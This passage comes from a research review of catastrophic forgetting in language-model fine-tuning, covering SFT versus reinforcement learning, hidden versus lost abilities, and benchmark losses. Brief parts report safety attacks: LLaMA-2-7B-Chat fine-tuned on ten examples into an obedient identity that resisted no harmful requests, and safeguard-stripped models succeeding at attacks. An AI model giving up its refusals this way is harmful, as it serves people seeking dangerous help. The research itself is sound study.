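These results don't explain how copying correct answers can make a model wrong about something else. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the teacher's style is enough to cause this. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct replies to 2 + 2, but a teacher may always write "4". SFT trains the model to copy this preference along with the answer, while a reward that depends only on correctness is the same for all three replies.

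Their model gives each possible output a score that depends linearly on the prompt, then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose it has four outputs, each with a probability of 0.25, and the teacher writes "4". One training step changes the weights behind each output in proportion to these numbers:

| Output | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| "4" | +0.75 | +0.125 |
| "four" | −0.25 | +0.125 |
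| "5" | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| "five" | −0.25 | −0.125 |

SFT raises the logit of the teacher's output by one minus that output's probability, and lowers the logit of each other output by its own probability. Reinforcement learning changes each output's logit by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, which is 0.5 here. On average, both methods raise the logits of the right outputs and lower those of the wrong ones. SFT also makes the logits of "4" and "four" differ, while reinforcement learning keeps them equal.

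That gap can turn into errors because the model replies with its highest-scoring output. The style preference is stored in weights that respond to the prompt, so on the different prompts of an earlier task, a wrong answer in the favoured wording can outscore every wording of the right answer. Liang and colleagues prove that, for a certain span of training, SFT must cause some errors on the earlier task while reinforcement learning causes none.

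The theorem assumes that the model begins with perfect accuracy and no preference between styles, that the new task's prompts have a nonzero average, and that the teacher's preference is stronger for one of the two answers than for the other. It also assumes exact averages over all prompts, whereas real training uses samples. Still, it fits the ParityMNIST results well, since labelling every even digit 0 is a matter of style.

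Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, look for the cause inside the network. They object that a KL divergence describes only the overall change in a model's outputs and can't show how the conflict arises. Their theory starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents far more features of text than it has dimensions, by giving each feature a direction that is nearly at right angles to the others. If f_i is the direction of feature i and a_i is its strength, the network reads off

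a_i + Σ a_j (f_i · f_j),

where the sum runs over the other active features and is pure interference.

Pretraining text is so varied that any two features are rarely active together. If each occurs independently in 1% of passages, both occur in one passage in 10,000, and training strongly favors keeping their directions apart. Narrow training data repeatedly activate the same few features, and according to the theory, their directions then merge. If the overlap between two features rises from 0.05 to 0.6, a passage that contains only one of them at full strength produces a false reading of 0.6 for the other instead of 0.05, which may be enough to change the next word.

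This is a possible mechanism for the distance view, although narrow data is also central to it. Chen, Zhu and Wang apply the theory only to SFT, and it assumes an idealised network in which each feature has its own row of virtual weights. The theory does not yet explain why reinforcement learning on equally narrow questions would do less harm.

### Where the distance fails to predict the loss

Later work has found the same pattern. *GFT* (2026) reports that SFT on mathematics lowered scores on other arithmetic problems and on science questions and produced the largest KL divergence from the starting model, while GRPO largely preserved those scores and stayed close to the starting model. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models that had already been through RLHF trained further on school mathematics, which weakened what they had learned from human preferences.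 Their helpfulness and safety scores both fell as the KL divergence grew, though less in larger models.

The relationship is less secure as a general law. Across the two smallest models in *Retaining by Doing*, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. After GRPO on Countdown, the smallest Qwen model had a KL divergence of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points on other tasks. After Self-SFT on MMLU, the same model had a divergence of 3.0 but lost 14.0 points. Longer answers may explain some of this difference, because KL divergence is summed over an answer's tokens. But in every comparison on a single task, GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the smallest loss, so distance predicts forgetting better within a task than between tasks.

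*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between how far training moved the model and how much it forgot on one dataset, and often a negative one on another, but each comparison included only six trained models. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compared GRPO with a method that makes random changes to the weights and favours those that raise the reward. The random method caused much more forgetting, which increased with KL divergence. GRPO showed no such relationship, perhaps because it included a KL penalty and never moved the model far. The circuit measurements in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also raise doubts that KL divergence alone fully predicts forgetting.

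Part of the difficulty is that researchers measure the distance on the new task, while the loss occurs on old ones. *TMS* (2026) proves that if answers are scored from 0 to 1, the average score on a set of prompts can change by at most the average of √(2 KL), where KL is the KL divergence on each of those prompts. A divergence of 0.02 on every old prompt would therefore limit the loss to 20 percentage points. The same divergence on new prompts sets no such limit, because the model may have changed more on the old ones.

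Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the new task is a good substitute only when it resembles the old ones. They also suspect that earlier studies made reinforcement learning look safer than it is. Lai's team, for instance, used datasets that were two to seven years older than the model, so it may have seen similar material in pretraining and found it easy to retain. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, another model that takes images, on five recent tasks in turn:

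| Method | Accuracy just after each task | Accuracy on all five at the end | Average on general tests (59.5 before training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |

Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than SFT, but scores still fell by 11 to 14 points on the new tasks and 6 to 9 on the general tests. Adding a KL penalty to GRPO made the model learn less without reliably improving its final accuracy across three model sizes. As with InstructGPT, the penalty applies to current prompts and does not directly protect performance on earlier ones.

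### From checkable answers to human preferences

Nearly all the reinforcement learning in these comparisons uses a program to check answers, whereas RLHF uses a reward model to score them. When a program checks the answers and every answer in a group is right, they all get the same reward, so GRPO stops changing the model on that question. A reward model nearly always scores one answer above another, so training can keep moving the model away from where it started long after its answers are good enough.

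Reward models also respond to style. In the theorem about style, reinforcement learning is protected only because the reward is the same for "4" and "four". If raters prefer warm or lengthy replies, RLHF trains that preference into the model, much as SFT copies a teacher's style, and could cause the same kind of error.

The KL penalty also has a different purpose in the two settings. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider it essential in RLHF, where it limits over-optimisation, but unnecessary when a program can check both the correctness and length of an answer. The finding that GRPO causes little forgetting without a KL penalty therefore does not show that developers could safely drop the penalty from RLHF.

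InstructGPT is the obvious counterexample to the claim that on-policy training is generally safe. Its RLHF stage trained on the model's own answers with a KL penalty, yet its reading comprehension still ended far below GPT-3's. Most of that loss may have come from the SFT stage. If it didn't, the distance view can explain the loss only if training on human preferences moved the model a long way, and the published scores don't show how far it moved.

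The training runs were also short. Chen and colleagues used 10,000 to 13,000 prompts, usually for two passes, and Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models for one or two passes. Shenfeld's team says the link between KL divergence and forgetting remains untested in the largest models. A direct test for RLHF would be to train copies of one model on the same human preferences, some with on-policy answers and some with fixed pairs, and compare how much mathematical ability they lose at equal reward and at equal distance from the original model.

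## The view that the ability is hidden rather than lost

The comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning mostly count a new wrong answer as a lost ability, but a model may answer wrongly even though it could still solve the problem. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models to estimate the nutritional content of meals from English descriptions. When the input was "Hello, world!", one model replied with an amount of carbohydrate. Tang and colleagues count this as forgotten language understanding, but the model may have learned to treat every input as a meal even though it could still tell a greeting from a meal.

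On the hidden-ability view, much of the forgetting that researchers measure is of this second kind. Further training changes which task the model performs in response to a prompt, or how it sets out its answer, while the older ability stays in the weights. The main argument is that a model builds up an ability over a very long training run, yet its score can collapse within 150 steps of new training. So little training seems more likely to have redirected the ability than erased it. The lack of working in GPT-4's answers in June 2023 could be an example.

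### Which task the prompt calls for

The idea goes back to Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan's *Understanding catastrophic forgetting in language models via implicit inference* (2024). They proposed that a model infers from the prompt which task it faces, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the new data. Tang and colleagues use a similar picture, which treats the probability of an answer as a sum over possible tasks:

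P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, task).

Suppose a model answers algebra questions correctly 90% of the time when it works through them and 10% of the time when it gives a quick reply. If it works through a question with probability 0.9, its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If fine-tuning reduces that probability to 0.05, accuracy falls to 14%, although the model is as good as ever at working through problems. Now suppose that rewording the question multiplies the odds of working through it by 100. The probability rises from 0.05 to about 0.84, and accuracy recovers to 77% with no change to the weights.

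Kotha and colleagues introduced conjugate prompting to look for a wording that brings back an ability the model seems to have lost. The tester rewrites the problem so that it looks less like the fine-tuning data but still requires the same ability, then converts the answer back. If the fine-tuning data were in English, for example, the tester could translate the question into another language.

Regression, the task of finding a rule that links inputs to outputs, is a simpler example. Suppose the inputs 1, 2 and 3 have the outputs 2, 4 and 6, and the model must predict the output for 4. If its fine-tuning data contained only rules that leave the input unchanged or triple it, the model may wrongly apply one of those rules. Multiplying the outputs by 10 gives 20, 40 and 60, which look like neither rule. A model that can still do regression in general should then predict 80, which divided by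 10 gives the right answer, 8.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites Kotha and colleagues' finding that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. Where this happens, it is strong evidence that the ability was only hidden, because changing the prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model cannot have relearned anything.

*Synthesis by Design* (2025) describes a drop in mathematics performance that may have a similar cause. Fine-tuning lowered Qwen-2-7B's score on the MATH problems from 46.2% to 39.7%. The model went from solving to failing 9.1% of the problems, so it must also have newly solved about 2.6%. The original model tended to write longer answers that drew on more background knowledge, and the paper suggests that fine-tuning suppressed the retrieval of this knowledge. A simple way to test this hypothesis would be to ask the fine-tuned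 model to list the relevant theorems before it solves each problem.

### Facts that come back

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call a drop in performance "spurious forgetting" when the underlying knowledge remains intact. They attribute the drop to a decline in task alignment, the model's ability to apply its knowledge to a particular task.

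To test this, they invented 200,000 people, each with six facts such as a birthday and an employer. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of these people and then taught it to answer questions about them. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 people who were not in its earlier training data. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

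The team then retrained the model on half of the old questions for one pass and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the second half returned to nearly 100% when the retraining began at step 150, and to 96% when it began after all the training on new people. Nearly all the facts had therefore survived, since learning one person's birthday can't teach a model another's, and accuracy would have stayed close to zero if the facts had been lost. However, the retraining was substantial, covering about 50,000 people, more than the task that had caused the drop.

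Much less training was enough to restore refusals in an experiment on safety. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B-Chat initially resisted every harmful request in a standard test. After ten passes through ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity, it resisted none. Zheng and colleagues then trained it for ten passes on ten harmful requests, each paired with the original model's refusal, and it resisted about 99%.

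This result looks more dramatic than the one with invented people but is weaker evidence. Refusing is a single behaviour that applies to many requests, so a model with no earlier safety training might also learn it from ten examples. Retraining such a model in the same way would show how much of the recovery depended on what the first model had kept. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) suggests that these changes are easy to make and reverse because task alignment is mostly only a few tokens deep.

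Abilities can also return without any retraining on old material. Zheng and colleagues trained another Meta model on eight tasks in turn. Its accuracy on some tasks fell sharply, occasionally to zero, then rebounded as training continued. Palit and colleagues reproduced this in a controlled setting. They trained a model on two sets of invented facts, A and B, and then only on new facts that overlapped with B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and then began to decline slowly.

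They explain this with a small model in which a vector represents the subject of each fact:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e.

Here μ is a direction that all subjects share, e is a direction specific to one subject, and both have length 1. The specific directions are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap between any two subjects is about α. Training on one fact moves the internal representation of another in proportion to that overlap, so training on the new facts shifts the representations of all the old ones in the same direction. If the new answers all come from B's half of the vocabulary, this shift raises the score of every answer in that half.

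Suppose that, for a fact from A, the right answer scores 5, the next best answer in A's half scores 2, and the best answer in B's half scores 1. If the shift adds 6 to the scores in B's half, the best answer there rises to 7, and the model wrongly gives that answer. The right answer still leads A's half by 3 points, and subtracting the shift would make the model choose it again. Palit and colleagues found that for most facts in A, the right answer still led A's half even when performance on A was at its lowest.

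The recovery comes from normalisation, a step in the network that keeps the size of each representation fixed. A large common shift therefore shrinks the parts that distinguish one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, it needs those parts to answer correctly, so training reduces the shift, which also makes the old facts accessible again. The team also tested the explanation in a pretrained language model, where removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts.

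But when the new answers came from the whole vocabulary, recall of the old facts declined steadily and did not recover. So whether new training hides old knowledge or erodes it depends on the data.

### From hidden to gone

Whether the ability is hidden or lost also depends on how long the training lasts. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial language in which each symbol can expand in six ways. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only three of the six. The share of the other three in the models' output soon fell from one half to almost zero. But when those three appeared in the prompt, the models still interpreted them correctly and used them to predict what came next. This ability also declined, but only after orders of magnitude more training.

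The two kinds of loss depend differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each weight update. If every update pushes a weight in the same direction, the weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If the updates point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the distance is about η√t. Reaching a given distance D therefore takes

t = D/η steps for a steady push, and t = D²/η² steps for random drift.

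Cutting the learning rate η to a third should make change driven by a consistent signal in the data take three times as long, and change driven by accumulated noise in the updates take nine times as long. In the experiments, the change in behaviour followed the first pattern and the loss of the underlying ability followed the second. Luo, Lee and colleagues conclude that the consistent signal suppresses the old behaviour, while the noise slowly damages the ability that supports it.

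The researchers saw the same order of events in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only after that. The model recovered French immediately when the researchers put it back into the training data before the deterioration, but relearned it much less well when they did so afterwards. In two larger code-writing models fine-tuned on formatting details, the two stages appeared only in some cases.

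These results limit how widely the hidden-ability view applies. A recoverable ability may be lost if training continues, and the later damage comes from weights drifting from their starting point, as the distance view suggests. Some forgetting may also be unavoidable, since *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's limited capacity sets a lower bound on forgetting, even with replay.

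### Asking the earlier model to finish the answer

Tang and colleagues propose SFT-as-context, a method that uses both the fine-tuned model and the model from before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model answers the question first. The earlier model then receives the question, this answer, and an instruction to keep the answer unless it contains a definite error or breaks a requirement of the task. The earlier model writes the final reply, and neither model needs further training.

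Tang and colleagues tested 19 pairs of models on 11 benchmarks. The next table gives some of their average scores, in percent:

| Test | Earlier model | After SFT | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval), mathematics models | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA), programming models | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
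| Replying in the user's language, nutrition models | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |
| Recognising input that is not food, nutrition models | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

Recovery is the number of points regained divided by the gap between the two models. SFT on mathematics lowered the IFEval score by 18.6 points, and the combination regained 17.1, or about 92%. Across all the tests of general ability, the combination recovered 94.2% of the gap on average, while keeping 92.0% of what fine-tuning had gained.

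SFT-as-context can succeed where both models fail. On mathematics problems with extra rules, such as using no capital letters, a reply was a full success only if it gave the right answer and followed every rule. The earlier models succeeded 21.1% of the time and the fine-tuned ones 15.1%. SFT-as-context reached 30.7%, more than the 27.2% that would have come from always choosing the better of their two replies.

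This is useful to developers, but it is poor evidence that the fine-tuned model has a hidden ability, because the earlier model writes the final reply and its weights never changed. When Tang and colleagues instead had the fine-tuned nutrition models revise their own answers, the models replied in the user's language only 1.3% of the time and recognised non-food input 17.9% of the time, slightly less often than before. The original prompt had already told them to do both. If these abilities were still present, that instruction and a chance to revise weren't enough to bring them out.

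The method also fails when the fine-tuned model gives an answer that the earlier model should have refused to give. Tang and colleagues combined seven models with versions that other developers had altered to remove their safeguards. Attacks succeeded 17.4% of the time against the original models, 71.1% against the altered ones and 62.3% against the combinations. The original models still had their safety training, but they were instructed to keep an answer unless it broke the task's requirements, so they mostly kept the harmful answers.

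Tang and colleagues did not apply the method after reinforcement learning because they found almost nothing to recover. In 11 pairs of models from before and after such training, the average IFEval score fell 0.22 points, from 42.78% to 42.56%. The eight models with 1.5 billion weights gained 0.6 points on average, while all three with 7 billion lost between 2 and 3.1 points. The smaller models had started at 36.8%, so their scores had less room to fall. The training was for reasoning, mostly in mathematics, so the result supports the earlier findings about RLVR but does not show what RLHF does to the same ability.

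### Damage inside the network

If SFT only hides old abilities, the parts of the network that produce them should be largely unchanged. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* looks for changes in these parts of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training on science questions. It focuses on attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another, and tries to identify the circuit, the set of heads the model relies on for a task.

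The method compares the model's internal activity on two versions of a chemistry question, for example with a different molecule in each. For every head, it mixes the two activities:

mixed activity = (1 − m) × activity on the original + m × activity on the altered version.

When m is 0 the head works as usual, and when m is 1 it behaves as if the model had been given the altered question. An algorithm adjusts the values of m to make the altered question's answer as likely as possible, with a penalty on the sum of the values to keep the number of changed heads small. The heads it selects form the circuit. The researchers ran this search on the original model, the model after SFT and the model after reinforcement learning, and compared the results.

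The original circuit had 297 of the model's 576 heads. The SFT circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original ones. The circuit after reinforcement learning had about 296 and included 68%. A random choice of 265 heads would include about 46% of the original ones, and a random choice of 296 would include about 51%. The SFT circuit's overlap with the original is therefore only slightly above chance, while the reinforcement learning circuit's overlap is clearly above it.

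The paper concludes that SFT disrupts circuits more than reinforcement learning does and causes more forgetting. It also reports that the model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier performance even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's in KL divergence. This would be an exception to the link between KL and forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues found. But the paper gives neither the KL values nor the scores on the earlier tasks, so readers can't judge how large the exception is.

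The evidence against hidden abilities is also indirect. The study traced circuits for chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, but not the heads behind common sense or programming, where it looked for forgetting. A model might also perform the same task with different heads. The paper describes its reinforcement learning as a continuation of the SFT run. If so, many original heads rejoined the circuit without any training on old tasks, which would suggest that some of the disruption was reversible. The results come from one model, and the search may select somewhat different heads each time.

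### Testing for a hidden ability

To find out whether a model has lost an ability, researchers can try to recover it in four steps, starting with those that interfere least with the model.

The first test is to change the prompt. The tester reads some of the failed answers, corrects any scoring errors, and then rewords the question, asks the model to show its working or uses conjugate prompting. The new prompt must not give away part of the solution. If the score returns to the reference model's level under the same prompt, the ability is intact and only the default behaviour has changed. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the ability is lost, because another prompt might still work.

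Next, the tester adds a few solved examples to the prompt, which helped with the programming models that Harmon and colleagues tested. The weights are still unchanged, but the examples may teach the model something or bias its behaviour, which is a particular problem in tests of truthfulness or safety. Harmon and colleagues therefore suggest examples that show only the format of a question and its answer. If the ability returns with those, format was the obstacle, whereas with full examples the model could have learned the method from the prompt.

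If examples fail, the tester can sample many answers to each question. A model that succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts. If p has fallen to 2%, a single attempt will usually fail, but 100 attempts will include a right answer 87% of the time. This would show that the model can still produce a solution and that training has made it rare. The questions must be hard to guess, since ten random guesses among four options would include the right one 94% of the time. For a fair comparison, the reference model needs the same number of attempts.

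Brief retraining comes last because it changes the weights, so the tester can no longer be sure that the ability was there before. For example, after the two-weight model from the beginning was trained on task B, its output on task A was 0.5 instead of 1, and no rewording could help because the input to A is always (1, 0). With the same step size as before, retraining on A brings the output above 0.95 in 11 steps, compared with 14 for a model that starts at zero. The first model relearns faster because its weight starts closer to the right value, even though it could not do the task before retraining.

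Quick relearning therefore shows that some trace of the earlier training remains, but it doesn't show that the ability is intact. Two controls make it more informative. One is to test the model on material that the retraining could not have taught, as Zheng and colleagues did with their invented people. This works better for facts than for mathematics, where practice on some problems helps with others. The other is to give the same retraining to a similar model that never had the ability. Only the difference in how fast the two models learn is evidence of retained knowledge.

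### If users cannot bring it out

For a user, an ability that nobody can bring out in ordinary use is as good as lost. Someone who asks a nutrition model a question in French and gets an answer in English is not helped by French that survives somewhere in the weights. A developer who found a special prompt that restored the ability would still have to put that prompt into the product, or retrain the model, before claiming to have fixed the problem. Benchmarks with ordinary prompts are therefore the right measure of what users have lost through an update.

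The distinction still matters for deciding how to restore the ability. A change of prompt may be enough if the ability is intact, but a damaged one needs new training and perhaps old data that the developer no longer has. The French experiment also suggests that delay can make recovery harder, because the model recovered the language easily only while its internal representations were sound.

The distinction matters even more when a developer wants to remove an ability. Luo, Lee and colleagues point out that a model may still have the ability underlying an unwanted behaviour after that behaviour has been suppressed. If an ordinary prompt fails to produce dangerous instructions, that shows only how the model responds to that prompt, and a more determined user may find another that works.

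## How much is lost at each training stage and over repeated updates

Benchmarks with ordinary prompts show how much released models have lost in practice, but not whether an ability is gone or only hidden. Harmon and colleagues ran 12 public benchmarks on almost 30 pairs of models, comparing each model before and after a stage of training. The questions were multiple-choice, and the models usually wrote out their reasoning before answering.

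The team counted both gains and losses and corrected them for guessing with the formula given earlier. The correction is the same for both, so the corrected gain minus the corrected loss normally still equals the change in ordinary accuracy.

Guessing also inflates a model's initial accuracy. On questions with k options, a model with accuracy a can answer about (ka − 1)/(k − 1) of them without guessing. A model that gets 60% of four-option questions right can therefore answer about 47% without guessing. If it then forgets 7 of every 100 questions, also corrected for guessing, it has lost about 15% of those it could originally answer without guessing.

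### Losses by stage

The table gives some of the results for models with 7 or 8 billion weights, as percentages of all questions after the correction for guessing.

| Starting model | Further training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained | More pretraining, on code | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained | More pretraining, on mathematics | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained | Post-training into a chat model | 8.2 | 11.0 |
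| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | Post-training into a chat model | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | Reasoning examples from DeepSeek R1 | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat model | Small set of reasoning examples (s1.1) | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat model | Large, varied set of reasoning examples (OpenThinker3) | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat model | Large set of reasoning about code (Nemotron) | 17.7 | 6.7 |

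After most of these updates, the model lost the correct answer to between 7 and 13 of every 100 questions. Harmon and colleagues call this low to moderate, and it is much less than they expected from earlier research on successive training. Turning a pretrained model into a chat model, or training it to reason, usually gained more correct answers than it lost, while more pretraining on a single field lost more than it gained.

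Average scores hide much of this forgetting because gains offset losses. When Qwen2.5 14B became a chat model, it lost 8.0% of the questions (right before, wrong after) and gained 8.9% (wrong before, right after), so its average hardly moved. On "knowledge" tests it lost 23.4% and gained 5.1%, while in mathematics it lost 6.2% and gained 17.8%.

Mathematics was one of the areas that gained most from post-training. When the 8-billion-weight Llama was trained into a chat model, it lost 7.3% of the mathematics questions and gained 19.3%. When it was trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek R1 instead, it lost 3.3% and gained 35.0%. Harmon and colleagues think much of the gain comes from following instructions better, which lets a model use knowledge it already had. These results make it hard to argue that post-training generally damages mathematical ability, though a particular update still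 can.

The largest losses in many models were in a group called "culture", where Llama lost 25.3% of the questions when it became a chat model. This group contains only two tests, one about sports and one about film recommendations, so its results are weak evidence about culture in general. Prompts for pretrained models included worked examples, while those for chat models usually did not, which could account for some of the gains and losses.

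Changes in how a model answers also explain part of the worst results. Like the programming models mentioned earlier, the Nemotron models sometimes put their answers inside code. Models trained on code also replied with a number when the test required the letter of an option. The most extreme case was OpenMath2, a Llama model trained on mathematics, which got 28.8% of all questions wrong after having answered them correctly before that training. In mathematics, the figure was 17.1% of questions, out of the 30.5% it had previously answered correctly. Training on mathematics is unlikely to have erased more than half of the model's mathematical knowledge, so much of that fall probably came from a change in how it answered.

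The range of subjects in the training data mattered more consistently than the amount of data. Models trained on small sets of reasoning examples changed little, and one 32-billion-weight model, LIMO, lost only 2.6% of the questions. With large sets, losses ranged from 1.3% to 28.8%, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained them, though training on a mix of subjects appeared to reduce them. The model with the 1.3% loss, INTELLECT-2, was trained with reinforcement learning. It also gained only 1.4%, so the training may have changed it very little.

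Harmon and colleagues grouped SFT with reinforcement learning because they produced similar results. This seems to conflict with the finding that SFT causes more forgetting, but the released models also differ in their data, starting points and amount of training. The experiments that trained the same model with each method on the same prompts are better evidence of how the methods differ.

### Larger and smaller models

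Among the Qwen2.5 chat models, the loss fell from 8.5% of questions with 3 billion weights to 6.7% with 32 billion. The larger model also started with more knowledge, so the loss as a share of prior knowledge fell more steeply, from 17% to 9%. For the versions specialised in code, the loss at the same stage was 27% of prior knowledge with 3 billion weights and 12% with 32 billion.

The trend does not hold for every subject. On the "knowledge" tests, the smallest Qwen2.5 chat model lost 6.8% of the questions and the largest lost 15.3%. Harmon and colleagues also cite a report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in which instruction tuning made even a model with 67 billion weights worse at completing sentences.

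Model size had a stronger effect in early work on RLHF. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that small models got worse on a wide range of tests after RLHF. Their models with 13 and 52 billion weights improved on tests without worked examples and scored about the same as before on tests with worked examples. An alignment tax was therefore avoidable even in 2022, although InstructGPT, a larger model, had got worse at reading and translation.

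OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gives a similar result for a much stronger model. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the model's underlying capability. These averages rule out a general collapse on this kind of test, but not losses on individual questions. The report came out before the June 2023 update, so its results don't cover that update.

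### Supervised examples compared with preferences

Developers usually combine SFT with preference training, so comparing a pretrained model with a chat model cannot show which part of post-training caused a loss. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately. They further trained seven chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, for legal or medical work. They used SFT alone, preference training with DPO alone, or SFT followed by DPO.

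CapTrack uses 28 existing benchmarks and divides what they measure into three groups:

| Group | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | What the model can do under ideal prompting | Knowledge, reasoning, use of other languages |
| WILL | What the model does by default | Refusing, covering the main points, length of answers |
| HOW | How reliably the model carries out instructions | Output format, use of tools, consistency over a conversation |

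The first group corresponds to capability and the other two mostly to behaviour. Thede and colleagues define forgetting more broadly than usual, as any harmful drift in the three groups. They report relative changes, so a fall from 50% to 45% counts as a loss of 10%, not 5 points.

By this measure, SFT caused an average loss of 12.7% and DPO about 2.5%. In the main experiments, DPO used a lower learning rate and different data, either of which could explain its smaller loss. The team therefore repeated the comparison with the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size for both methods, and the loss from DPO was still under 3%.

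The size of the effect depended heavily on the model family. After SFT on legal data, the average changes included these:

| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the main points | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of lists, tables and similar formatting | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

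Many of the largest changes were therefore in how the models replied. A lawyer might prefer a shorter answer with fewer lists, so the average loss of 12.7% does not mean that the models lost 12.7% of their knowledge. On the tests of knowledge and skills, Llama scored 4.3% lower after SFT and Gemma 11.3% lower, mostly in mathematics and programming, while Qwen stayed stable. The Llama models also wrote 13.6% fewer reasoning steps, a similar but much smaller change than the one in GPT-4's answers about primes.

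Standard tests could miss serious losses. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a general knowledge test and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but 16.4% lower on tasks in other languages. Across the seven models, size did not consistently predict how much a model lost.

DPO sometimes reversed the effects of SFT. Llama's loss in following instructions shrank from 13.5% to 1.7% when DPO came after SFT, and its coverage of the main points ended 4.8% above the original model's. Mathematics also partly recovered. The preference data included general reasoning and programming, so the recovery may have come from the data as well as the method. But DPO applied to the original models lowered performance in other languages by up to about 9% and made Llama 7.1% worse at refusing unsafe requests.

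DPO caused little forgetting even though it trained on fixed answers, which complicates the idea that on-policy data is what protects a model. SimPO, which also uses fixed pairs, behaved much like SFT in Shenfeld's experiment. Unlike SimPO, DPO compares the model being trained with a reference model, and Thede and colleagues suggest that this link to the original model limits the drift. However, the two experiments used different tasks and settings, so this explanation remains untested.

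The comparison is evidence against the claim that training on human preferences is the main source of loss, at least with DPO, but it is inconclusive for RLHF. All seven models had already been post-trained, so another round of preference training may have added little new. DPO also omits RLHF's reward model and the new answers the model generates during training.

Thede and colleagues trained the medium-sized models on legal data with GRPO. The average loss was similar to that from DPO, but some models became noticeably worse at following instructions. The experiment still did not test the whole RLHF procedure.

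A direct measurement would test the same model on identical prompts immediately before and after RLHF with a learned reward model, then count how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. InstructGPT's published scores come closest, but they are averages for each test, and the losses in the table are measured from GPT-3, before the SFT stage. Neither Harmon's comparison of released models nor CapTrack isolates the RLHF stage in a newer model. How much of the loss comes from RLHF itself is therefore still unknown, although the total loss from post-training is often modest.

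### When one update follows another

Small losses could add up if a developer updates a model many times, and average scores may not show it. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and each update makes it lose 10% of the answers it knows and learn 15% of those it doesn't. It loses 6 answers and gains 6 each time, so its score stays at 60. The next table tracks the 60 questions it could answer at the start, assuming that every known answer is equally likely to be lost and every unknown one equally likely to be learned.

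| Updates | Total score | Original 60 still right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 54 |
| 2 | 60 | 49.5 |
| 5 | 60 | 41.7 |

After five updates, the model gets about 18 of the questions it originally answered correctly wrong, although its score has never changed. The number it still gets right would eventually settle at 36, because later updates also restore some old answers. Real questions differ in how easily updates change their answers, so a model might repeatedly lose and regain the correct answers to a few questions and lose fewer of the rest.

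Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied successive rounds of instruction tuning in models with 1 to 7 billion weights. According to a summary by Harmon and colleagues, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about 10%, and larger models lost more. The Qwen2.5 chat models show the opposite trend. The larger models may have lost more partly because a small model's score can't fall much if it starts out little better than chance.

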